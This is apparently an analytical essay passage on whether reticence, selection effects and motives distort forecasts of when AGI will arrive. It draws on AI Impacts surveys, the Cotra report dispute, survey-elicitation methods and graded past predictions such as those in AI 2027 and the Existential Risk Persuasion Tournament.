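The group suggests several reasons why forecasts that AI will arrive soon are published more often than later ones. People like to announce views that they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is also likely to worry and write about it more than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying book. Collections of predictions can also leave out later forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing for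 a person in conversation, before 2030. One collection counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast and left out Kapor's.

Anonymous surveys avoid much of this. Answering takes little effort, most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and respondents can't build a reputation through their answers.

The 2015 comparison counts against strong reticence among people who speak in public. Suppose the people who write about AI privately expect it in 15 years, while the much larger number who only answer surveys expect it in 30. If the writers all add 5 years to look respectable, the public median is 20 years, still ten years earlier than the survey median, so the comparison doesn't reveal the shading. If they all add 20 years, the public median is 35, five years later than the survey median. The comparison could therefore miss shading of a few years, because enthusiasts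 write more, but not shading of decades.

The comparison leaves out people who stay silent. A professor who expects AGI in 10 years but never mentions it leaves no public statement to compare with her private view, and she may not answer surveys either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI Impacts' first survey got replies from 352 of 1,634 researchers, or 21%. The response rate was 15% in the 2023 round and 10% in the latest.

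A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, suspected that many researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the invitation. If those researchers also expect AGI later, the survey's dates are too early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the full paper on that round, reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups that could be identified, but response rates can't be compared by opinion, because the opinions of those who didn't reply are unknown.

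A better test would compare what the same people say in public and in private, but little such evidence exists. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters mention some company researchers they respect who say, both in public and in private, that they expect AI to automate AI research soon. If that impression is right, these researchers aren't giving early dates only for a public audience. The team gives the point little weight, since many other researchers expect this to happen later.

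There is similar anecdotal evidence on the other side. One person recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that their listeners keep this to themselves. They did so because they feared others would hear that AI was important enough to get involved in without hearing that it was dangerous, not because they were afraid of looking alarmist.

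In 2017 a researcher asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, to draw their probabilities of AGI over time without seeing one another's curves. The eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and their median was 2034. A year earlier, respondents to an AI Impacts survey had given 2061. The institute attracted people who took advanced AI seriously, so selection could account for most of the gap. Even so, an outsider who relied on the survey would have guessed wrong about these academics' views.

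### Who becomes an expert

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, reports that in the forecasts it analysed, people working specifically on AGI gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts suspects a selection effect, because optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI, but it acknowledges that AGI researchers may know more.

If the gap does come from selection, the smaller group's average forecast should be further off. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers whose average forecast is exactly right, and the 50 most optimistic go into AGI and give dates averaging 20 years earlier than the other 950. The 50 are then 19 years too early on average, and the 950 are one year too late. This would not hold if the whole field were reluctant to give early dates, because the overall average would then be too late and the 50 might be closest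 to the truth.

AGI researchers are a small group, but they made 13 of the 41 public predictions since 2000 in AI Impacts' collection. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) raises the same suspicion that they are predisposed to early dates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists the selection of optimists among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

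Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics among them were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI which improves AI would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may have seen more capable systems, they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or they may own shares that gain value from such expectations. The academics may dislike sounding alarmist. Interviews can't separate these explanations, because each side may sincerely hold the view that suits it.

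### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

Carlsmith's principle, that a forecaster should immediately make any revision she can foresee, also gives a test for slow reactions, which the economist William Nordhaus set out in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecaster uses everything she knows, her earlier revisions don't help predict the direction of her next one. If her revisions keep going the same way, she has been reacting too slowly.

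Reticence could make a forecaster's revisions predictable. Suppose a professor has published a forecast of 2060, then sees evidence that supports 2035. She doesn't want to look flighty, so each year she closes 40% of the remaining gap. Her next three forecasts are 2050, 2044 and 2040, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted each move.

However, Nordhaus's test can't detect a constant skew. If a forecaster always adds ten years to her honest date, her revisions will be exactly as unpredictable as an honest forecaster's. The test can only find pressure that slows people's revisions or changes over time.

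AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions in four rounds. It published the December 2024 answers in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the 50% dates for the questions about every task and every occupation.

| Survey round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
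| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for every task moved earlier three times, by 1, 13 and 5 years. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The first was also too small to count as a revision. The forecast date for every occupation moved 28 years later before it moved earlier.

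Other results suggest that forecasts did not move steadily earlier before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though too few replied for the change to be statistically significant. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third rounds, and the 13-year drop followed.

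So the surveys look more like honest surprise than like people slowly giving up a date they never believed. The last two revisions, of 13 years and then 5, also fit a group that moves about three-fifths of the way towards its final date each time, which would put that date at about 2039. But almost any two shrinking numbers fit such a pattern, so the next round will be a better test than the last two.

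The surveys are poorly suited to Nordhaus's test in any case. Each round surveys researchers who have recently published, so the median can move because the respondents are different, even if nobody has changed their mind. The result also depends heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, researchers asked for the year matching a given probability gave a median of 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year gave 34. AI Impacts uses both forms in every round, which should keep the difference between them from creating a trend, but that difference is larger than any of the revisions.

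A median date also moves later as time passes. If respondents had given machines the same chance of arriving in each future year, and had learned nothing after 2016, their median date would have moved from 2061 to about 2069. Their forecast moved 19 years earlier measured from 2061, but 27 years earlier measured from 2069.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are better subjects because they have published their revisions one by one. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060 in 2021. By April 2025 he had revised it five times, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 1 in 32.

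Lifland recalls that in 2021 he generally assumed people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for having them, so he discounted what they said. He now gives dates close to the ones he was discounting, so by his own account the correction made his forecasts too late. He also thinks he moved towards shorter timelines in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people who held them.

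The team's dates then moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from 2027 at the start of 2025 to about 2030 by that November, while Lifland went from 2031 back to 2035. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half, in a post that opened "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Outsiders can check most of the reasons the AI Futures Project gave in April. METR had revised its measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, the newest models had kept to the faster trend, and the team cut its estimate of how long that task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Nordhaus would expect a good forecaster to revise in both directions and give reasons. But a forecaster who followed the opinion of her circle would also have made such revisions, because that circle grew doubtful of rapid progress after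 GPT-5 and more confident of it again in early 2026.

### How much room a model leaves

One of Kokotajlo's reasons in April 2026 was harder to check. He had assumed that a company could do without human programmers only once AI could manage tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Every forecasting model of AI progress contains choices like this, and a forecaster under pressure can make them in whichever direction suits her.

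The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a model simple enough to show how much difference such choices make. It forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers now. Kokotajlo assumes that u − 1 keeps doubling every d months and that the Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. The wait in months is then

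d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

The table uses figures that Kokotajlo mentions in the update, including some that he considers too high or too low.

| Speed-up now (u) | Doubling time (d) | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the estimate of Anthropic's own staff | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.2, METR's higher figure | 5 months | 33 months |
| 1.04, METR's lower figure | 5 months | 44 months |

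With August 2026 as the starting point, the same formula gives dates from spring 2027 to spring 2030. A forecaster who wanted a particular year in that range could choose inputs that produce it and cite a source for each one.

Kokotajlo tried not to look at the results while choosing his model's inputs. He also used two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, and was struck that all three gave basically the same answer. That is reassuring as long as his guesses for one method didn't influence his guesses for the others. A reader pointed out that his dates and Lifland's hadn't moved closer together, although the two men share a model and most of their evidence, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

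The best-known dispute over this kind of freedom concerns a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to estimate how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, which she defined as software that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050.

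In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky charged that a wish to seem respectable had determined the forecast date. His own institute had a stake in how the foundation gave out its money. He says well-meaning people settle on whatever belief wins approval from "the weighted average of facial expressions on people you care about". He thinks that before ChatGPT this meant a date about 30 years away, and that afterwards the pressure changed direction, so naming a date before 2055 no longer took courage. He therefore counted only opinions from before ChatGPT as evidence about what had gone wrong.

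Yudkowsky's theory can explain both a late forecast before ChatGPT and an early one after it, so neither can refute it. But he also claimed that people who forecast earlier dates had no power over the foundation's money, which insiders could check. One insider replied that many staff expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of the AI safety funding went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than those in the two reports Yudkowsky was attacking. Yudkowsky had said in advance that he would count only control over grants or publicity, not private dissent. Grant records would be better evidence about that control than anyone's recollection, though they would show what the foundation prepared for, which may differ from what its staff believed.

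Scott Alexander blamed the error in Cotra's report mainly on one input, the speed at which algorithms improve. A reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less decided the conclusion in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had estimated that input correctly, she might have adjusted another one to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not dishonesty.

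Alexander replied that she'd had little room for choice, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she did the work. She had rounded its figure down and said so, and he thought rounding it up would still have given a date that was far too late. Looking into the matter made him believe the social explanation less.

The reader answered by citing Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040. She listed about five changes to the model that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She wrote that the changes came largely from thinking more and talking to people, not from events in the world. The reader admitted that this didn't prove social pressure, and called the hypothesis "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

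Alexander is probably right about the one input, and the reader is right about the model as a whole. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replaced each number with one he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start from an intuition and then hunt for numbers that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already think. The twenty-year difference between his median and Cotra's means that pressure could equally have set either date.

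The timing of her revision doesn't settle the question either. She moved her forecast to an earlier date before ChatGPT came out, so she wasn't following the public, but opinion among her colleagues may already have been shifting. Yudkowsky suggested looking at rewards instead. He said that when the foundation held a contest for essays that might change its views, all the money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. It would be hard to learn much from that without reading the losing entries.

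Survey results depend on modelling choices too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to choose how to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Suppose half the respondents have a median of 10 years and half have one of 100, and everyone thinks the yearly chance of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, stays constant. Averaging their probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, gives a combined median of 26 years. The geometric mean of the medians is 32 years and the ordinary mean is 55.

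### When a sceptic says "near"

A statement against interest is a claim that runs against the speaker's known incentives, which makes it stronger evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and you ask someone whose income depends on being sceptical. He says "far" 90% of the time if AGI is far away, and still says it 80% of the time if AGI is near.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and you ask a forecaster who has an incentive to say "far". He would say "far" 80% of the time if AGI were near and 90% of the time if it were far. If he says "far", the chance that AGI is near falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. You have learned almost nothing, because he would probably have said it anyway. If he says "near", the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. For an AI company's founder with the opposite incentive, "near" would raise the chance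 only to 53%, and "far" would lower it to 33%.

How much we learn when a sceptic says advanced AI is near depends mostly on how rarely he would say so by mistake. The table compares him with an unbiased expert and a more stubborn sceptic.

| Speaker | Says "far" if AGI is far | Says "far" if AGI is near | Chance AGI is near after "far" | Chance AGI is near after "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert | 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |
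| Sceptic | 90% | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| Stubborn sceptic | 99% | 80% | 45% | 95% |

The unbiased expert is more informative than the ordinary sceptic whichever answer she gives. So when the ordinary sceptic speaks against his own interest, his statement is stronger evidence than what he usually says, but weaker than good evidence from someone without a stake. The stubborn sceptic's change of mind is the strongest evidence, because he would almost never have changed it in error.

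Conversions are also easy to miscount. Of 100 sceptics like the one in the second row, about 10 will say "near" even if AGI is far away, and about 20 will if it is close. Journalists report the conversions and ignore the sceptics who don't change their minds, so a reader who hears of three famous converts can't tell from that whether AGI is close or far away.

A revision that goes against the forecaster's interest is more credible, but only if it is clear what that interest is. Geoffrey Hinton's reversal left him less at ease but more influential, and investors in AI can gain from either kind of forecast. Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025 are a clearer case. He had just published a scenario called *AI 2027*, so moving his median to 2030 invited ridicule, which makes the revision more credible than another step towards an early date would have been. Several newspapers made the change look bigger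 than it was by comparing his new median with the scenario's date, which the team had considered the single most likely year. His median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten had tried adjusting for people's motives when forecasting, and repeatedly found the adjustments easy to justify but actively misleading. The reader preferred to judge people by what they said and their track record. Lifland's experience in 2021 fits that warning.

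### Making it safer to answer

Social scientists have ways of asking about opinions that people would rather hide. One is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one version, every researcher privately tosses a coin before answering "Do you expect AGI within ten years?" She says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can be sure that a yes is her real opinion, because the coin may have landed heads.

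The researchers can still estimate what share of the group really expects AGI within ten years. If that share is s, the share saying yes should be 0.5 + 0.5s, so when 60% say yes, s is about 20%. The protection reduces precision, and in this example the survey would need six times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question. That would be hard to achieve with a 10% response rate.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, pays people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% say "within ten years" and the group had predicted 20%. Each person who said so scores the logarithm of 0.3 / 0.2, about 0.41. The other 70% say "later", against a prediction of 80%, and score about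 −0.13.

Prelec's method works because people who hold a view usually think it is more common than others do. A professor who expects AGI soon will guess that quite a few colleagues secretly agree, so she expects her true answer to be more common than the group predicts. If enough respondents reason this way and everyone else answers truthfully, her best strategy is to tell the truth too.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI forecasters that uses either method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* comes closest. One of its questions, like the institute's AGI question, asked experts to predict what panellists would say. The average expert thought 23% of them would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the institute's scenario of rapid progress. This resembles half of the truth serum. If the institute also asked for the panellists' own views, which is the other half,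 it could see whether early dates were more common than its experts assumed.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to limit pressure to conform. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. Nobody had to defend an unpopular rating in person, though seeing what others think can pull people towards the group. The experts rated the size of risks, so we can't tell from the study whether anonymity would change anyone's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

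Adding an indirect question to a survey is easier than using either method. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 from a direct question about every task. A researcher who gives a later AGI date than she believes has less reason to misstate past progress in, say, speech recognition, so a large gap would have suggested that researchers were holding back their real views. This gap is small, and some of it is expected because a single area should reach human level before all of them do. None of these methods would detect motivated reasoning.

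## Which way past forecasts have missed

It is too early to check most forecasts of AGI, but the dates have passed for many smaller forecasts about AI, such as those about exam scores, company revenues and the end of particular jobs. If dread or fear of ridicule makes forecasts too late, AI should regularly reach milestones before the predicted dates. It often has on tests of ability, but forecasts that particular jobs would end have more often been too early.

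### Exam scores that came early

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt was surprised that it was so high, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. A Google system scored 50.3% in mid-2022, about three years ahead of the forecast. Steinhardt gave a talk that year titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022).

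The forecasters may not have tried very hard. The $5,000 prize for each benchmark was spread over four questions and 60 to 70 people, or less than $20 per person per question. But more effort from specialists might not have helped, since at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's first review of the contest, suggested looking at what had happened to earlier benchmarks after their release. The best score on one of them, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

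Steinhardt corrected this error in his own forecasts for the following June, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). On MATH, the actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had been slightly too fast. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, it fell at the 66th, so he had been slightly too slow.

A larger check comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to what AI later achieved.

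| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each column were one person's opinion and the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But whatever made AI better at MATH probably made it better at the Olympiad too. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the smallest of the separate figures. The four outcomes are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

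The institute's newer panel, whose experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, also seems to have underestimated progress. It forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI reached 33%. The benchmark's maintainers keep adding problems, so the two scores may be for different sets of problems.

### Promises that came due

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

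By early September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and only one, that AI would win gold at the Olympiad, had come true. Apart from Hinton's, the misses all came from company heads. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

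In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, grades 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI. One person expected AI to reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The only prediction that underestimated AI was Taylor's own, about whether it could solve a particular word puzzle.

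Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so her list leans towards early misses. Also, until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast that fails will have been too early, however good forecasters are as a group. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2032, and 100 forecasters have named years spread evenly from 2023 to 2042, so that they are right on average. Someone who checks at the end of 2026 will find 20 who were wrong, all of them too early. The 50 who named years after 2032 can't be shown wrong yet.

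Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how far off they were. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Suppose something takes 15 months. A company head who predicted six months was off by nine months, and a sceptic who predicted ten years was off by almost nine years, but a website that collects bold promises will probably include only the company head.

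Todd's own forecasts of AI progress were too slow. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. But the article also projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued, and AI reached that level sooner.

Brooks's scorecard of his own predictions is better suited to catching forecasts that were too late. In many entries he gives a year before which something will not happen, so the entry is wrong if it happens sooner. The scorecard, whose eighth review came out at New Year 2026, is mostly about machines that work in the physical world, such as driverless cars and household robots. Caution has served him well there. For instance, no robot yet behaves like a dog. But his record on robots is weak evidence of whether his caution would work as well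 for software.

### *AI 2027* against its own calendar

Unlike most people who expect AGI soon, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted what would happen along the way. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), gave figures for benchmark scores, company revenues and computing power. In early 2026 they graded the 2025 part and found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, something that took ten months in the scenario would take about 15 in reality.

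The scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best system scored 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. But OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. The team thought this gave the subject too much weight, so it averaged by category instead and got between 58% and 66%. A team that mainly wanted to look right could easily have justified publishing the higher figures. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%.

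Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the scenario began to look too slow on one measure. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the doubling in pace it had found. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speed-up the scenario had not expected for another five months. Even the most aggressive of the three models the team published in August, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

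Other safety researchers were surprised too. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Dread may explain why these forecasts were too late, but a simpler explanation is that the best measurements had pointed away from a speed-up. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up from AI in early 2025, and mainly for that reason it graded that part of the scenario as behind schedule.

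The November estimate may also be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) puts the figure for benchmark scores alone at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. It would be premature to say that the forecast in *AI 2027* was too late, but the same team's August forecast probably was.

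### Test scores and the economy

The examples so far suggest that AI beats forecasts on exams and falls short of them at work. A survey that asked the same people about both shows a less clear pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the answers of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, whom the website AI Digest recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were far from typical.

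| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
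| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents' benchmark forecasts were nearly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Although they were enthusiasts, their largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue, which grew 4.8-fold in a year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that this doesn't explain the miss, since even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

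The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate that people with long ones predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. This may be because some customers can adopt AI much more easily than others. A programmer can subscribe to a tool in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to replace its radiologists has to decide who will sign the reports and who is liable for mistakes, and radiologists do other work besides reading scans. AI companies' sales could therefore grow very quickly while most jobs changed slowly. That would also justify forecasting a much later date for the automation of every occupation than for a system that can do every task, though perhaps not the gap of more than half a century that researchers have given in AI Impacts'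 surveys.

The contrast also partly reflects who made the forecasts. The exam forecasts that proved too late came mostly from people in contests that paid for accuracy. Several of the job forecasts that proved too early came from people who sell AI. If company heads had entered Steinhardt's contest, they might have been too early on MATH, and if his forecasters had been asked about radiologists, they might well have said the job was safe. The evidence for a real difference between exams and the economy is therefore weaker than the list of famous failures makes it look.

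### From a late forecast to a motive

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no careers in AI to protect. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They still underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. If reticence about AI had caused this, we would expect them to be more cautious than the experts about AI but not about other subjects.

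The tournament also asked about green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them worse on AI and better on green technology. A general habit of expecting little change explains both results.

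People who do well in forecasting contests have probably learned to be wary of dramatic change, and with good reason. Individual forecasters in the tournament, including experts, failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. AI was one of the few subjects where this wariness made forecasts less accurate.

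A social motive is still possible. Superforecasters may value a reputation for sobriety, which would make them cautious about hydrogen and AI alike, so the comparison rules out only a pressure specific to AI. They had also seen the experts' arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion. Google's result on MATH came out soon after the tournament began, yet the superforecasters still assigned too low a probability to further progress. Steinhardt had learned from the same result within weeks, but he studied AI for a living, while the superforecasters also had to answer questions about pandemics and nuclear weapons.

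Honest conservatism and pressure should produce different errors. Forecasters who assume that the recent pace will continue will be late whenever progress speeds up and early whenever it slows down, whatever the subject. Those who fear looking alarmist should be late mainly when the answer is alarming. The 2025 survey asked about both alarming and ordinary outcomes. Its respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. But they gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for hacking and 65% to one for autonomy, and OpenAI raised those too. Their worst miss was on revenue, which isn't an embarrassing subject to forecast, so the errors don't match how alarming the answers were.

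Respondents' forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low because some of them overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores, which would attract scrutiny. Forecasters who adjust too much for other people's motives can therefore underestimate AI progress, even if they have no motive of their own to underestimate it.

Accuracy about near-term progress doesn't separate people with long timelines from people with short ones, either. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Some people with long timelines expect fast progress on benchmarks but think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. According to Epoch AI, this is the main disagreement between Ege Erdil,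 a co-founder of Mechanize, and Lifland.

Motives could affect the judgement of when AI's test scores will amount to AGI more than they affect any of the forecasts in this section. A professor who fears ridicule has little reason to shade her forecast of a maths score, because the result will be known within a year or two and she will look foolish if she is far off. But she can safely add 20 years to her date for AGI. Accurate short-run forecasts therefore don't show that someone's timeline is free of pressure. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on settled questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

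Strong incentives don't guarantee large errors. Company leaders probably have more money at stake in AGI than anyone else, but in Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic. Gary Marcus, whose reputation depends on doubting language models, predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and Taylor graded the prediction correct.

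The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, it will be the superforecasters' worst mistake yet, but a habit of expecting little change would explain that mistake too. Asking the same people now for both the AI test scores they expect in 2030 and their AGI dates would reveal more. Someone whose scores prove right but whose AGI date proves far too late must have gone wrong in inferring the date from the scores, a step where no past trend was pulling her toward expecting little change.

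## Do the pressures toward near and distant dates cancel?

If some people have reasons to give early dates for AGI and others have reasons to give late ones, their errors might offset each other and leave the average forecast about right. Anyone who believes the errors cancel can stop worrying about forecasters' motives. Participants in the 2019 dispute over *The AI Timelines Scam* debated a similar claim without settling it.

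### The 2019 dispute

In her essay, Jessica Taylor argued that social and economic pressures distort AI forecasts, especially toward near dates. Entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects tend to get more funding, and paying for an AI project makes more sense if AI is possible soon. She gave the example of the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019, which never happened. Taylor puts the European Union's funding for his Human Brain Project at 1.3 billion euros.

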